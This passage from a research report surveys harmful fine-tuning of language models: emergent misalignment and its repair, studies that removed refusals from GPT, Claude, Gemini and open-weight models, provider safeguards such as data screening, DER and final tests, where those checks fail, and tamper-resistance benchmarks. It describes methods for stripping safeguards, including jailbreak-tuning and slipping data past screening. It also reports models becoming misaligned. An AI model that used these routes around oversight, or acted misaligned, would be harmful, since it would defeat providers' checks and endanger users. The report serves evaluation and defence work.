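Tagade and colleagues trained GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5-32B and Seed-OSS-36B on data that causes emergent misalignment, then tried to reverse the effect with more training. They first trained GPT-4.1 to express a taste for unpopular art and music, which raised its average score on four tests of bad behaviour from 0.03 to 0.49. Further training on any of four harmless datasets lowered the score to between 0.05 and 0.08.

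The repairs also worked to some degree on the open-weight models. On Qwen, correct financial and medical advice worked best, and teaching the model to recognise its own writing worked least well. On GPT-4.1, that method had worked about as well as the others. Seed-OSS-36B recovered less completely than Qwen.

The models differed more when the harmless training came first, as a precaution. Training on correct advice reduced GPT-4.1's later misalignment on average, but worsened Qwen's when the harmful data was risky financial advice. The tests were not exactly matched, because the harmful datasets differed. Even so, a developer that had tested the precaution only on Qwen might have rejected something that helps its own model.

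Experiments on open-weight models did lead to one remedy that worked on GPT-4o, a closed model. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their open-weight models during training and found that misalignment usually appeared after a model had learned most of the coding task. OpenAI's service didn't provide such copies for GPT-4o, so they slowed the training down instead by using a much lower learning rate. GPT-4o's gap fell from 2.38 points to 0.56, while the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the task. They tried only one lower rate, and the result doesn't prove that misalignment also appears late in GPT-4o's training.

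### Which senses of transfer the studies support

The studies below fine-tuned both open-weight and closed models. The figures are comparable within a row but not between rows.

| Study | Result in closed models | Result in open-weight models | Transfer supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo: 88.8% after ten harmful examples | Llama-2-7B-Chat: 50.0% | Same-procedure, with some evidence of a shared weakness |
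| Bowen and colleagues | Four GPT models learned harmful behaviour, two of them disabled before scoring | 24 models, with larger ones generally learning more | Same-procedure |
| Murphy and colleagues, *Illusory Safety* | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku: above 80% | A 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model: above 80% | Possibly a shared weakness, since the data differed between models |
| Kazdan and colleagues | GPT-4o: 57%; Claude Haiku: 72% | Also succeeded | Same-procedure |
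| Yoon and colleagues | Four GPT models: 55% to 82% | Also succeeded on small Llama and Qwen models | Same-procedure |
| Schreiber and Goldstein | GPT-4o: gap of 2.38 points out of 10 | 12 models: gaps from −0.97 to 3.74 | Same-procedure, but only for some models |
| Costa and Vicente | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o: gaps of 51.7 and 28.0 points out of 100 | Two large Qwen models: gaps of 21.1 and 30.0 | Same-procedure, with some evidence of a shared weakness |
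| Tagade and colleagues | GPT-4.1: average rose from 0.03 to 0.49 | Qwen2.5-32B and Seed-OSS-36B also became misaligned | Same-procedure |

Most of this evidence supports same-procedure transfer. There is less evidence for shared weaknesses, because only Qi and colleagues and Costa and Vicente found a further pattern shared by their closed and open-weight models. None of the studies tested predictive transfer by recording a forecast for a closed model before training it. Comparisons made afterward are discouraging, because open-weight results would have greatly underestimated the damage to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1.

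In the matched comparisons with published scores, closed models mostly did not hold up better than small open-weight models fine-tuned on the same data. This counts against the common reassurance that small open-weight models are unusually fragile.

### Other explanations for the results

Some of the differences between closed and open-weight models may come from how they were fine-tuned rather than from the models themselves. Qi and colleagues could set only the number of passes through the data for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Costa and Vicente used LoRA for the Qwen models but describe OpenAI's service as training all the weights. They set the learning rate for the GPT models as a multiple of OpenAI's default. Such choices can matter more than the model. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, for example, full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples removed most of a Llama model's refusals, while LoRA on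 the same number left them intact.

Providers' filters limit which results researchers can obtain. OpenAI's safeguards disabled two of Bowen and colleagues' models and interfered with an experiment in which Tagade and colleagues tried to make GPT-4.1's misalignment worse. The same experiment went ahead on Qwen and Seed-OSS. Providers also change their filters after researchers report a problem, so if an old experiment fails when repeated today, the model may still be just as vulnerable.

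The eleven closed models are a small sample and are not independent. Seven come from OpenAI, and models from one developer may share much of their data and safety training. Results can also change with the random seed, as they did for three of Schreiber and Goldstein's open-weight models.

Researchers also have more reason to publish an attack that works than one that doesn't. Suppose 20 teams try to weaken a closed model, eight succeed, and only those eight publish. A reader would see a success rate of 100% when the true rate is 40%. This bias matters a lot for estimates of how easily closed models lose their safeguards, but much less for whether they can lose them, because one well-documented success is enough to show that they can.

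### The models are several generations old

The closed models tested in the 2026 studies were not recent ones. Yoon and colleagues tested every OpenAI model that supported their kind of fine-tuning in April 2026, and the newest were from the GPT-4.1 family. Tagade and colleagues describe GPT-4.1 as the largest leading model that the public could fine-tune through OpenAI. The newest Google model in any of these studies is Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the only Anthropic model is a version of Claude Haiku.

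Outsiders will soon be unable to repeat the OpenAI experiments. According to OpenAI's schedule, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access to fine-tuning in May 2026, and those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it in July. The remaining customers will lose access in January 2027. Soon afterwards, OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, including every fine-tuned copy.

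It isn't clear whether the age of these results makes them overstate or understate the weaknesses of current closed models. Domingues and colleagues found the least emergent misalignment in the two newest open-weight models, which might mean that newer training methods help. But their result for Qwen3.8-27B may only reflect how little of that model their add-on could reach. Murphy and colleagues also found that some newer closed models were worse than older ones at maintaining their refusals.

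The best open-weight models of late 2026 are closer in general ability to the leading closed models than GPT-4.1 is. For questions that depend on ability, they may be better stand-ins than the closed models researchers have tested, but testing them can't show how well a current closed model's own safety training holds up. Google still lets customers tune Gemini 3.5 Flash, so an outsider could at least repeat the part of Qi and colleagues' experiment that used harmless data, by training that model on an ordinary instruction dataset and counting refusals before and after.

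## What protects a closed model besides its own training?

Customers fine-tune a closed model on the provider's computers, so the provider can check the customer, the training data and the finished model, and can stop the job at any point. These safeguards have blocked some harmful fine-tuning. For example, OpenAI disabled two of the models that Bowen and colleagues had trained. But other researchers got harmful answers despite them.

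Suppose an insurance company wants to fine-tune a closed model to draft replies to letters, using 5,000 old letters with good replies. The fine-tuning job passes through several protections, and each can fail in a different way.

### Before training

The provider first decides who may train a model. McKay, writing for the news site Maginative, reports that OpenAI let any paying customer train GPT-4.1 nano on example answers. But only organisations whose identity OpenAI had verified could train another model, o4-mini, with reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the model writes answers and a grader supplied by the customer scores them.

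Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, also limits what people within a customer's organisation can do. According to its *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, ordinary users can train a model, but only an owner can put it into service. Account checks like these discourage abuse and make it easier to trace, but they don't stop an honest insurer from weakening a model's refusals by accident.

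Next, the provider screens the data. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, written when GPT-4o was among the newest models customers could tune, describes an automatic search of the uploaded file for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If the search finds anything above a set severity, the job fails before training starts. Microsoft tells the customer which categories caused the failure and doesn't charge for the job. The insurer's data might well fail this screening, since some of its letters will describe serious injuries.

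The size of a fine-tuning dataset doesn't show how risky it is. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, ten harmful examples were enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. Ten is also the minimum Microsoft requires for fine-tuning, and it tells customers that so few examples won't noticeably change a model's answers. That may be true for ordinary tasks, such as learning to write insurance letters.

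The text itself isn't a reliable guide either. In *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs*, Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) from the UK government's AI Security Institute concluded that checking training examples one at a time can't reliably prevent misuse, because data that looks harmless can still teach harmful behaviour. Wang and colleagues' tests on harmless data, with no attacker involved, also suggest this.

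A provider could instead estimate the effect of the whole dataset, for example by adding up risk scores like those Wang and colleagues calculated from a model's weights. But a lot of ordinary data is risky by this standard. Even the everyday instructions in Alpaca reliably weakened refusals in Cao and colleagues' experiments, so a provider that rejected every risky dataset would turn away many honest customers. A dataset score would probably be more useful for deciding which jobs need extra protection during training or closer testing afterwards.

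### During training

The simplest protection at this stage is to mix refusals into the customer's data, so that the model practises refusing while it learns the new task. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, compared this with methods from continual learning, the study of how to teach a model new tasks without losing old ones. They recommend a method called dark experience replay (DER), which works as follows:

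1. Before the customer's job starts, the provider runs its model on a few hundred harmful requests that the model refuses. It saves the requests along with the model's logits, which are the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities for the next token.
2. During the job, the service keeps returning to these saved requests between the customer's examples.
3. Each time, it measures how far the model's current logits have moved from the saved ones.
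4. It then adjusts the weights to reduce both this drift and the model's errors on the customer's task.

The quantity that training tries to reduce is:

total loss = loss on the customer's data + λ × ‖current logits − saved logits‖²

The number λ sets how much the drift counts. Suppose that only two tokens can begin an answer, "I" (as in "I cannot") and "Sure", and that their saved logits are 6 and 2. The model then begins with "I" 98% of the time. If training on the letters changes the logits to 4 and 5, that share falls to 27%, and the drift is (4 − 6)² + (5 − 2)² = 13. The next updates push both logits back towards their saved values. Mixing in written refusals also makes "I" more likely again, but it only teaches the model which token came next in the text, while DER also pushes the logits of all the alternatives back towards their saved values.

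To test these methods, Alssum and colleagues first fine-tuned the base version of Llama-2-7B for safety on 10,000 examples. They then fine-tuned it with LoRA on maths problems, film reviews or programming tasks. They used one saved request for every 20 customer examples. At that ratio, the insurer's job would need 250 saved requests.

After ordinary fine-tuning on entirely harmless data, attack success rates were 66.0% for maths, 46.4% for programming and 6.2% for film reviews. With DER, all three were below 1%. The next table shows the results when a tenth of the data was harmful.

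| Customer's task | Attack success rate, ordinary fine-tuning | With refusals mixed in | With DER | Task score, ordinary | Task score, DER | Harmless requests refused, ordinary | Harmless requests refused, DER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 76.7% | 5.8% | 2.3% | 22.4% | 20.8% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Film reviews | 78.3% | 6.4% | 5.9% | 94.5% | 94.3% | 1.0% | 8.9% |
| Programming | 86.9% | 7.2% | 1.7% | 20.1% | 19.5% | 0.9% | 16.1% |

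Mixing in refusals achieves most of the benefit. DER clearly improves on it for maths and programming, but hardly at all for film reviews. With DER, the rate was still only 4.8% when 30% of the maths data was harmful. Reducing the saved requests from 250 to 50 raised the rate only from 2.3% to 3.5%, so the method doesn't need much safety data.

The main drawback of DER is that the model refused one in seven harmless requests that sound dangerous (last column). An insurer using such a model could reasonably complain. Alssum and colleagues don't report how many of these requests the model refused before the customer's training, so DER may be causing the refusals or just preserving them. The saved requests are all harmful, so also saving some harmless ones that sound dangerous might help.

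Models fine-tuned with another method, learning without forgetting, refused only 1% to 3% of these harmless requests. The method uses no safety examples and keeps the model's activations on the customer's data close to their original values. But when the harmful share of the maths data rose from a tenth to a fifth, the attack success rate rose from 2.7% to 55.6%. The method's published rates are also identical for harmless and partly harmful data on all three tasks, which looks like a copying error.

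These results are limited evidence about commercial services because the harmful examples were obvious and the models were small and had received only light safety training. A provider's screening would probably have rejected many of the examples before training, and the study doesn't test DER against data disguised to look harmless, which is where Davies and colleagues found screening weakest. The models' size and light safety training may explain why maths problems did so much damage here but almost never weakened refusals in the released chat models that Cao and colleagues tested. DER also reduced the attack success rate on the maths task from 83.7% to 7.1% for Mistral-7B and from 78.8% to 4.0% for Gemma-2-2B, but nobody has published a comparable test on a leading closed model.

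Alssum and colleagues describe the loss of refusals as forgetting, which fits poorly with the evidence that fine-tuned models still recognise harmful requests. Their method doesn't depend on this explanation, since it keeps the model's outputs from changing whatever the cause.

### Testing the finished model

When the insurer's fine-tuning job ends, the provider tests the model before anyone can use it. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists 13 categories of harmful output, including hate, violence, instructions for self-harm and advice on illegal acts. If too many test examples in any category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories failed. Microsoft simulates conversations with the tuned model and blocks it if harmful answers are too frequent. Customers can't change the thresholds, and they can't avoid the test by pausing a job, because Microsoft also evaluates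 the partly trained copy before releasing it.

Testing the model after fine-tuning has a big advantage over data screening because it can catch bad behavior even when the training data looked harmless. Researchers also learn nothing about the model from a rejected file, whereas a failed final test shows them that the model produced harmful output.

The check covers only certain kinds of behaviour. For example, OpenAI's checks let through Bowen and colleagues' politically biased copy of GPT-4o. Copies of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 that became misaligned after training on insecure code must also have passed, since researchers were able to question them. A model that refuses fewer harmful requests than before also passes if it stays within the check's threshold. OpenAI advises customers to run their own evaluations for their particular use.

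Several checks help less if they miss the same things. Suppose two checks each miss one harmful job in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, one harmful job in 100 gets past both, but if they miss the same jobs, one in ten still does. Microsoft uses the same four categories of harm in its checks before and after training, so the two checks probably miss some of the same jobs. DER would add a different kind of protection, because it acts on the model directly and doesn't require anyone to detect harm in the customer's data.

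### Filters and monitoring

Once the insurer's model is in service, the provider can still filter requests and answers, usually with a separate model that blocks the harmful ones. Fine-tuning doesn't alter this filter, so it can keep working even if the tuned model no longer refuses anything. Microsoft lets customers set up their own filters but keeps these separate from the checks on fine-tuning, so loosening a filter doesn't also loosen the final test.

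Monitoring covers an account's activity over time, whereas a filter checks a single exchange. A provider might notice that the same customer keeps submitting jobs that fail, or that a model trained on insurance letters is getting many questions about chemistry. The provider can then suspend the account or withdraw the model.

Privacy limits how much a provider can learn from safety evaluations. Microsoft doesn't store training data for its evaluations and records only whether the customer may use the model. That suits an insurer with confidential letters but leaves Microsoft less to examine if the model later turns out to be harmful.

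### Who can still fine-tune a closed model

OpenAI has been closing its fine-tuning service in stages since May 7, 2026, when new organisations lost access. Inactive customers lost access on July 2, and the rest can start new jobs until January 6, 2027. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, fine-tuned copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini were due to shut down on October 23, 2026. According to a later OpenAI schedule, those of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions will shut down on January 14, 2027, so one trained on the last permitted day will work for about a week.

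OpenAI gives commercial reasons for ending self-serve fine-tuning. In an email quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026), the company tells developers that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions much better and that prompting is now cheaper and faster, so it is "seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". The quoted passages don't mention safety.

OpenAI offered one newer model, GPT-5, but only for reinforcement fine-tuning and only to selected customers. OpenAI's *Introducing AgentKit* (2025) describes a private trial with dozens of customers, which the company planned to extend. Microsoft moved its own version of GPT-5 reinforcement fine-tuning out of preview in May 2026, though customers still need approval (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft's list of tunable models from around that time has no OpenAI model newer than GPT-5, and Sawers reports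 that OpenAI won't add a newer one to its own service before that service closes.

Microsoft is keeping two older models, gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini, available for longer. In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on a Microsoft blog, the company reports hundreds of customers for fine-tuned versions of these models. By June 2026, Microsoft had extended training for existing customers into 2027, while everyone else lost access when the original models retired in October.

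| Provider | Closed models | Who can train them | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 and older | Customers who were still active in July 2026 | New jobs until January 6, 2027 |
| Microsoft | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini | Existing customers | At least until April 2027, with tuned copies usable until October 2027 |
| Microsoft | GPT-5, by reinforcement only | Approved customers | At least until the original model retires in February 2027 |
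| Google | Some Gemini models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash | Cloud customers | Still on offer in 2026 |
| Amazon | Some of Anthropic's Claude models | Business customers | Still on offer in May 2026, according to Sawers |

A researcher with an existing Microsoft account could still repeat some of the published experiments on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but the results might differ. Microsoft fine-tunes with LoRA, while OpenAI's service apparently trains all the weights. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, LoRA often weakened refusals less than full fine-tuning did. If refusals survived better on Microsoft's service, the training method alone might explain the difference.

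### Fewer people to misuse the service, and fewer to test it

Closing a fine-tuning service prevents some misuse. The service was an easy option for someone with little skill or money, because the provider supplied the hardware and small jobs were cheap. Running and retraining a very large open-weight model takes much more skill and money.

The closure makes little difference to anyone more capable. The best open-weight models are now well ahead of the models that most OpenAI customers could fine-tune, which date from April 2025 or earlier, and no provider checks what people do with open-weight models.

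The effect on research is harder to make up for. Davies and colleagues used OpenAI's own service to test their conclusion, as did everyone else who has published results on harmful fine-tuning of GPT models. Somebody who just wants harmful answers can switch to another model, but a researcher can't learn whether GPT-6 shares the weakness by testing a different one. Outsiders will have to rely on whatever OpenAI chooses to test and publish.

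However, most of this loss happened before the service began to close. Tests of GPT-4.1 were already weak evidence about OpenAI's current models, and ordinary customers could never fine-tune GPT-5. Letting a few vetted researchers fine-tune new models would help much more than keeping the old service running would have. That would also preserve most of the protection against misuse, since the public still couldn't fine-tune them.

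### If someone steals the weights

All these protections depend on the provider running the model. Someone who steals the weights or obtains a leaked copy has an open-weight model that its developer never prepared for release. They have no account to suspend, and the developer can't screen their training data or recall the copies. They can train without DER, skip the final test, and leave out the filters, which are separate from the model.

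Earlier use of DER wouldn't help much either. Alssum and colleagues assume that the provider controls the training and hosts the finished model. They show that refusals survive training that includes DER, but not that those refusals would survive a second round without it.

Theft also undermines the usual argument for layered protection. If several independent checks each miss a few harmful jobs, very few jobs should get past all of them, but someone who steals the weights avoids every check. That leaves only the model's trained refusals and any gaps in its dangerous knowledge, which are part of the weights. The thief would still need enough hardware to run the model, which could be a serious obstacle with the largest models, although LoRA makes retraining cheaper.

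Experiments on open-weight models are much closer to this situation than to a customer's fine-tuning job, because the person doing the training can use any data and method and faces no filters. A closed model's developer can reproduce those conditions by fine-tuning its own weights with all the outer protections switched off.

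## How are safeguards tested against harmful fine-tuning before release?

Before releasing a model, a developer can test how well its refusals survive harmful fine-tuning by tampering with copies of it. The developer trains each copy in a way that might weaken the refusals, sends it harmful requests and grades the answers. There is little public evidence that developers do this routinely. In July 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no indication that makers of open-weight models thoroughly tested them with the safeguards removed. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, report that Meta does not mention tampering in its accounts of its safety tests on Llama 2 and Llama 3.

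A badly run test carries its own risk, because a safeguard that survives a feeble attempt looks stronger than it is.

### A protocol in five steps

Put together, the recent studies suggest roughly this procedure:

1. State who might tamper with the model, what access they would have and how much they could spend.
2. Choose several kinds of tampering, including fine-tuning on harmless data.
3. Search over the settings for each kind, and repeat the most damaging runs with new random seeds.
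4. Measure harm and usefulness before, during and after each run.
5. Set aside the runs that ruined the model, then report the worst remaining result and the average.

The first step determines what the result means. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) compare model safeguards to safes. A safe with a TL-15 rating can withstand 15 minutes of attack by an expert burglar with a limited set of common tools. The rating doesn't cover an hour's work or other tools. A developer could make a similarly limited claim about a model, for example that it still refuses harmful requests after 1,000 updates on harmful data by any standard training method.

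Honest customers of a closed model train on harmless data, so the developer needs to know what an ordinary fine-tuning job usually does to the model's refusals. A malicious customer might get a few harmful examples past the provider's screening, and someone who steals the model could use any data and any method. The average result is a poor measure of the risk from either of them, because they can keep trying until something works.

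### The worst case, with a limit on lost usefulness

Heavy training can make a model answer every harmful request and also destroy most of what it knows. A tester therefore looks for the most harmful run among those that left the model useful:

worst case = max H(r), over all runs r with U(r) ≥ 0.9 × U₀

H(r) is the harmfulness score after run r, U(r) is the model's accuracy on a test of general ability after that run, and U₀ is its accuracy before any tampering. The factor 0.9 limits the loss of accuracy to 10% of U₀.

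Qwen3-8B shows why the limit matters. Before tampering, it answered 59% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten answer options per question. After the full fine-tuning run that produced the highest harmfulness score, it answered 18% correctly, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. The limit is 0.9 × 59% = 53.1%, so the tester rejects this run. Suppose another run leaves the model with 55% accuracy and a harmfulness score of 0.80 (both numbers are invented). The tester accepts this run because 55% is above the limit. The worst case is then 0.80 unless another accepted run scores higher, regardless of the rejected run's score.

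Sampling error makes the limit inexact. With 560 questions, the number used in the study this example comes from, an accuracy of 55% has a standard error of about 2.1 points. The invented run is only 1.9 points above the limit, so a different sample of questions might have excluded it.

A limit on how much knowledge the model can lose also suits some kinds of harm better than others. Someone who wants help with chemistry needs a model that still knows chemistry, but a badly damaged model might still write usable threats or abuse, so it seems sensible to also report the highest score without the limit.

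### TamperBench

The Qwen3-8B result comes from *TamperBench*, the most thorough published test of this kind. Researchers from the University of Waterloo, the non-profit FAR.AI and several other institutions tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families, with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters. Some are base models and others have had post-training, which means all training after pretraining, including any safety fine-tuning. Five are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to resist attacks.

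The team used nine kinds of tampering:

- full fine-tuning and LoRA on harmless passages from books
- full fine-tuning and LoRA on harmful examples
- fine-tuning on harmful examples in another language
- three variants of jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful examples with a particular framing of the request
- an attack that leaves the weights alone and alters the internal numbers that represent the prompt.

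For each pair of model and fine-tuning method, an automatic search ran 40 trials, using results from earlier trials to choose settings for later ones. That comes to 21 × 8 × 40 = 6,720 fine-tuning runs. Searching for the best settings for the attack on internal numbers would have taken too much compute, so the team ran it with fixed settings, and its scores may understate what it can do. From each set of trials, the team kept the run with the highest harmfulness score among those that lost at most 10% of the model's MMLU-Pro accuracy.

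Every model's worst case exceeded 0.74. For the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and no added defence, the worst case was between 0.86 and 0.90, and the average over the malicious kinds of tampering was between 0.82 and 0.85. Because the two are so close, an attacker hardly needs to choose the right method. If the average were 0.40, the attacker would have to search for a method that works well.

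The six methods that trained on harmful examples had average scores between 0.76 and 0.84 across all the models. One variant of jailbreak-tuning did best, scoring highest on 14 of the 21 models, but ordinary LoRA on harmful examples averaged 0.81. The choice among these methods therefore mattered fairly little after a reasonable search over settings. Harmless fine-tuning did much less damage. The two harmless kinds averaged 0.35 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct without added defences.

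A test report should give a model's score both before and after tampering, because a model with a high score afterward may have started with a high score. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.90 after tampering, among the highest scores, but it had scored 0.64 before.

The search looked for the most harmful run and applied the limit on lost accuracy only afterwards, so many of its 40 trials may have used settings that badly damaged the model. A search that applied the limit from the start might have found more harmful runs within it.

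The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be 'used at scale'* (2026) describes the 21 models as leading open-weight models. They are popular, but none has more than 8 billion parameters, while the leading open-weight models of 2026 are hundreds of times larger.

### Opposite effects of post-training

Post-training usually includes safety fine-tuning, but it did not consistently make models more resistant to tampering in *TamperBench*. After tampering, the post-trained Qwen3 models were generally less harmful than their base versions. Qwen3-4B's harmfulness score averaged 0.76 across the malicious kinds of tampering, compared with 0.84 for its base version, and its worst case was 0.85 compared with 0.89. The post-trained Llama 3 models were more harmful than their base versions, clearly so at 1 billion parameters but only slightly at 3 and 8 billion.

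The team also examined refusals and answer quality separately. After tampering, Qwen3-4B still refused 15% of harmful requests, compared with 9% for its base version, and its harmful answers were a little less specific and convincing than the base version's. Both versions of Llama-3-8B refused 10%, but the post-trained version scored slightly higher because it wrote better answers, apparently because the instruction-following skill it learned in post-training survived tampering better than its refusals did.

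Nobody knows what in the two developers' training caused the difference. Because the finding about post-training reverses between the two open-weight families, it gives no basis for guessing the direction of the effect in a third developer's closed model.

### Larger models

The team also ran 30 trials each on two larger models, using LoRA and a smaller set of harmful examples.

| Kind of tampering | Larger model | Score | 8-billion-parameter model | Score |
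|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA on harmful examples | Qwen3-32B | 0.86 | Qwen3-8B | 0.81 |
| LoRA on harmful examples | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 0.93 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.83 |
| Strongest jailbreak-tuning | Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | Qwen3-8B | 0.89 |

The larger models were about as easy to tamper with as the smaller ones, or easier, even though the search was shorter. This doesn't show that they lost more of their refusals, because the score also depends on the quality of the answers. The base versions of Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-8B refused almost equally often (12% and 10%), but the smaller model scored lower on average (0.76 versus 0.84) because it wrote worse answers. Better answers could also explain part of the rise in scores at 32 and 70 billion parameters.

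Repeating the whole procedure on one very large closed model would take 320 fine-tuning runs. To avoid most of these runs, a developer could search for the most damaging settings on a smaller model from the same series and try only those on the large one. That would work only if the same settings are damaging at both sizes, which the developer would have to check with at least a few independent trials on the large model.

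### What happened to the defended models

Most of the defences made little difference. Of the five published models with added defences, the one trained with TAR (tampering attack resistance) did best. Its worst case was 0.12 lower than the 0.88 of ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct. However, TAR cut the model's MMLU-Pro accuracy from about 45% to 18% before any tampering. Some of this drop came from answers in the wrong format, but accuracy was still only 24% with a more forgiving grader.

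The 10% rule compares each tampered model with the same model before tampering, so it doesn't count any damage the defence had already done. A developer should also compare the defended model with the undefended one.

The team then re-implemented seven published defences and applied them to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which gave 21 more defended models. On the two post-trained models, four of the defences changed the average score for malicious tampering by at most 0.04. Two others reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro accuracy from around 40% to below 10%, yet the models still averaged at least 0.70 for harm. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

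Some of these failures may come from the re-implementations rather than the methods. The team mostly used the settings from the original papers without adjusting them to each model. For one defence, it found no evidence of a benefit with either its own version or the original code. For another, training on the same data without the defence caused a similar loss of accuracy, so the data or the training settings probably caused the loss.

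Defences did better against a weaker attacker, who trained for at most 64 updates per run on data that was only 2% harmful. After the team tuned the defences' settings, one called Booster reduced the score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. A version of TAR reduced it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Against the stronger LoRA attack, every version, tuned or untuned, still scored at least 0.82.

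For a closed model, the weak attacker resembles a customer who gets a little harmful data past a provider's screening, and the strong attacker resembles someone who steals the model. A defence could therefore be useful in a fine-tuning service even if it wouldn't protect a stolen model. The team didn't test closed models. It also notes that it studied only safeguards based on refusal and that its runs on models above 8 billion parameters were preliminary.

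### What tampering reveals about attacks through text

Most people who misuse a closed model can only send it text, and a developer can't try every text, since there are more possible strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. A search over inputs therefore shows only that the model can behave at least as badly as the worst behaviour found. Che and colleagues suggest testing models under tampering, much as engineers test buildings under heavier loads than they should ever carry. A model's behaviour under tampering might give a cautious estimate of what some undiscovered text could make it do.

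One study used eight unlearning methods, which try to remove particular knowledge from a model, to suppress Llama-3-8B-Instruct's knowledge of hazardous biology. It tested 65 models, made up of copies saved during training and one published model. The study attacked each one in 11 ways, five through text and six through tampering, and measured how much accuracy the model regained on a multiple-choice test.

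One of the best models scored 26% on that test after unlearning, about the same as guessing. The most effective input text raised this to 28%, so a developer that tested only with inputs would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Tampering raised the score to 66%, close to the original model's 70%.

On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best of five text attacks. The UK AI Security Institute then tried its own text attack, which most of the research team could not access. Fine-tuning matched or beat that attack on 60 of the 65 models. This is good support for using fine-tuning as a cautious estimate, but the estimate was too low for the other five models. The 65 models also aren't independent, because most were saved at different stages of the same eight training runs.

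Milder tampering, such as pruning (deleting the least important weights) or fine-tuning on harmless data, better predicted which models would be vulnerable to text attacks. Both still tracked the institute's attack, though less closely than the other text attacks. Adding tampering results to text results also improved predictions of the worst text attack, raising the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83 when each prediction used four attacks.

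The evidence on refusals is thinner. Che and colleagues repeated the experiment with nine published versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, eight of them trained to refuse. Fine-tuning again tended to do more damage than text attacks, but with only nine models they found no clear correlation between the two. Tampering, however, correlated well with a commercial attack carried out over several turns of conversation.

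If nearly every model scores between 0.74 and 0.93 after determined fine-tuning, as in *TamperBench*, then fine-tuning gives a cautious estimate for refusals but barely helps identify which models are safer against text attacks. A developer would get much the same alarming score for a closed model that resists nearly every prompt and for one that complies easily. Milder tampering might separate the two, if the correlations found for unlearning also hold for refusals.

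Che and colleagues also found that most kinds of tampering were poor predictors of results on a different test of biological capabilities from the UK institute. All their models came from a single base model, so other families might behave differently. Still, a closed model's developer can run this tampering test and outsiders can't, so it is reasonable for a regulator to ask about it.

### Following safety during training

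Two models can end a test in the same state after very different histories. Suppose that a tester measures refusals every 100 updates, with these invented results:

| Updates | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A refuses | 95% | 90% | 90% | 85% | 80% | 10% |
| Model B refuses | 95% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Over the whole fine-tuning run, model A refused an average of about 80% of harmful requests and model B about 22%, so an attacker would have to do much more work to break model A. A test that measured refusals only at the start and end of the run would rate the two models equal.

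Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, build a measure on this idea. They fine-tuned 11 open-weight models for 500 updates on biology texts and tested them every 100 updates. Their subject was hazardous knowledge, not refusals. Safety at update t is the share of questions about hazardous biology that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. They multiply the two, so that a model can't score well by being safe and useless, and then take the area under the resulting curve:

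tamper resistance integral = (1/T) × ∫₀ᵀ safety(t) × capability(t) dt

T is the total number of updates. Dahlgren and Muhamed write the formula without dividing by T, but their published values are all below 1, so they must have averaged over the run.

The values ranged from 0.358 for Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini to 0.145 for a Llama model trained with TAR (0.161 elsewhere in the same paper). Size didn't predict the ranking. Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.334, higher than the 0.6-billion-parameter (0.277) and 4-billion-parameter (0.284) versions.

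If every question had four options, a model that guessed throughout would have a safety of 0.75 and a capability of 0.25, for a score of about 0.19. Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.194, which is hard to tell from guessing. The TAR model's safety was 0.917, meaning it got only about 8% of the hazardous questions right. That is far worse than guessing, probably because it often failed to give a readable answer.

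Small differences in the ranking mean little. A Llama 3 model defended with latent adversarial training scored 0.321, and the undefended comparison model, Llama 3.1, scored 0.316. Halving the number of examples per update changed the undefended model's score by 0.022, which is more than the gap between the two models. Each test has 100 questions, so a single accuracy measurement near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points.

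The idea is more useful than these first results. To apply it to refusals, a developer would need to test more often at the start, since Llama-2-7B-Chat lost most of its refusals within six updates. A first check after 100 updates would have missed the entire decline. Dahlgren and Muhamed also found that models sometimes recovered temporarily, so the final measurement isn't always the worst.

### Random seeds

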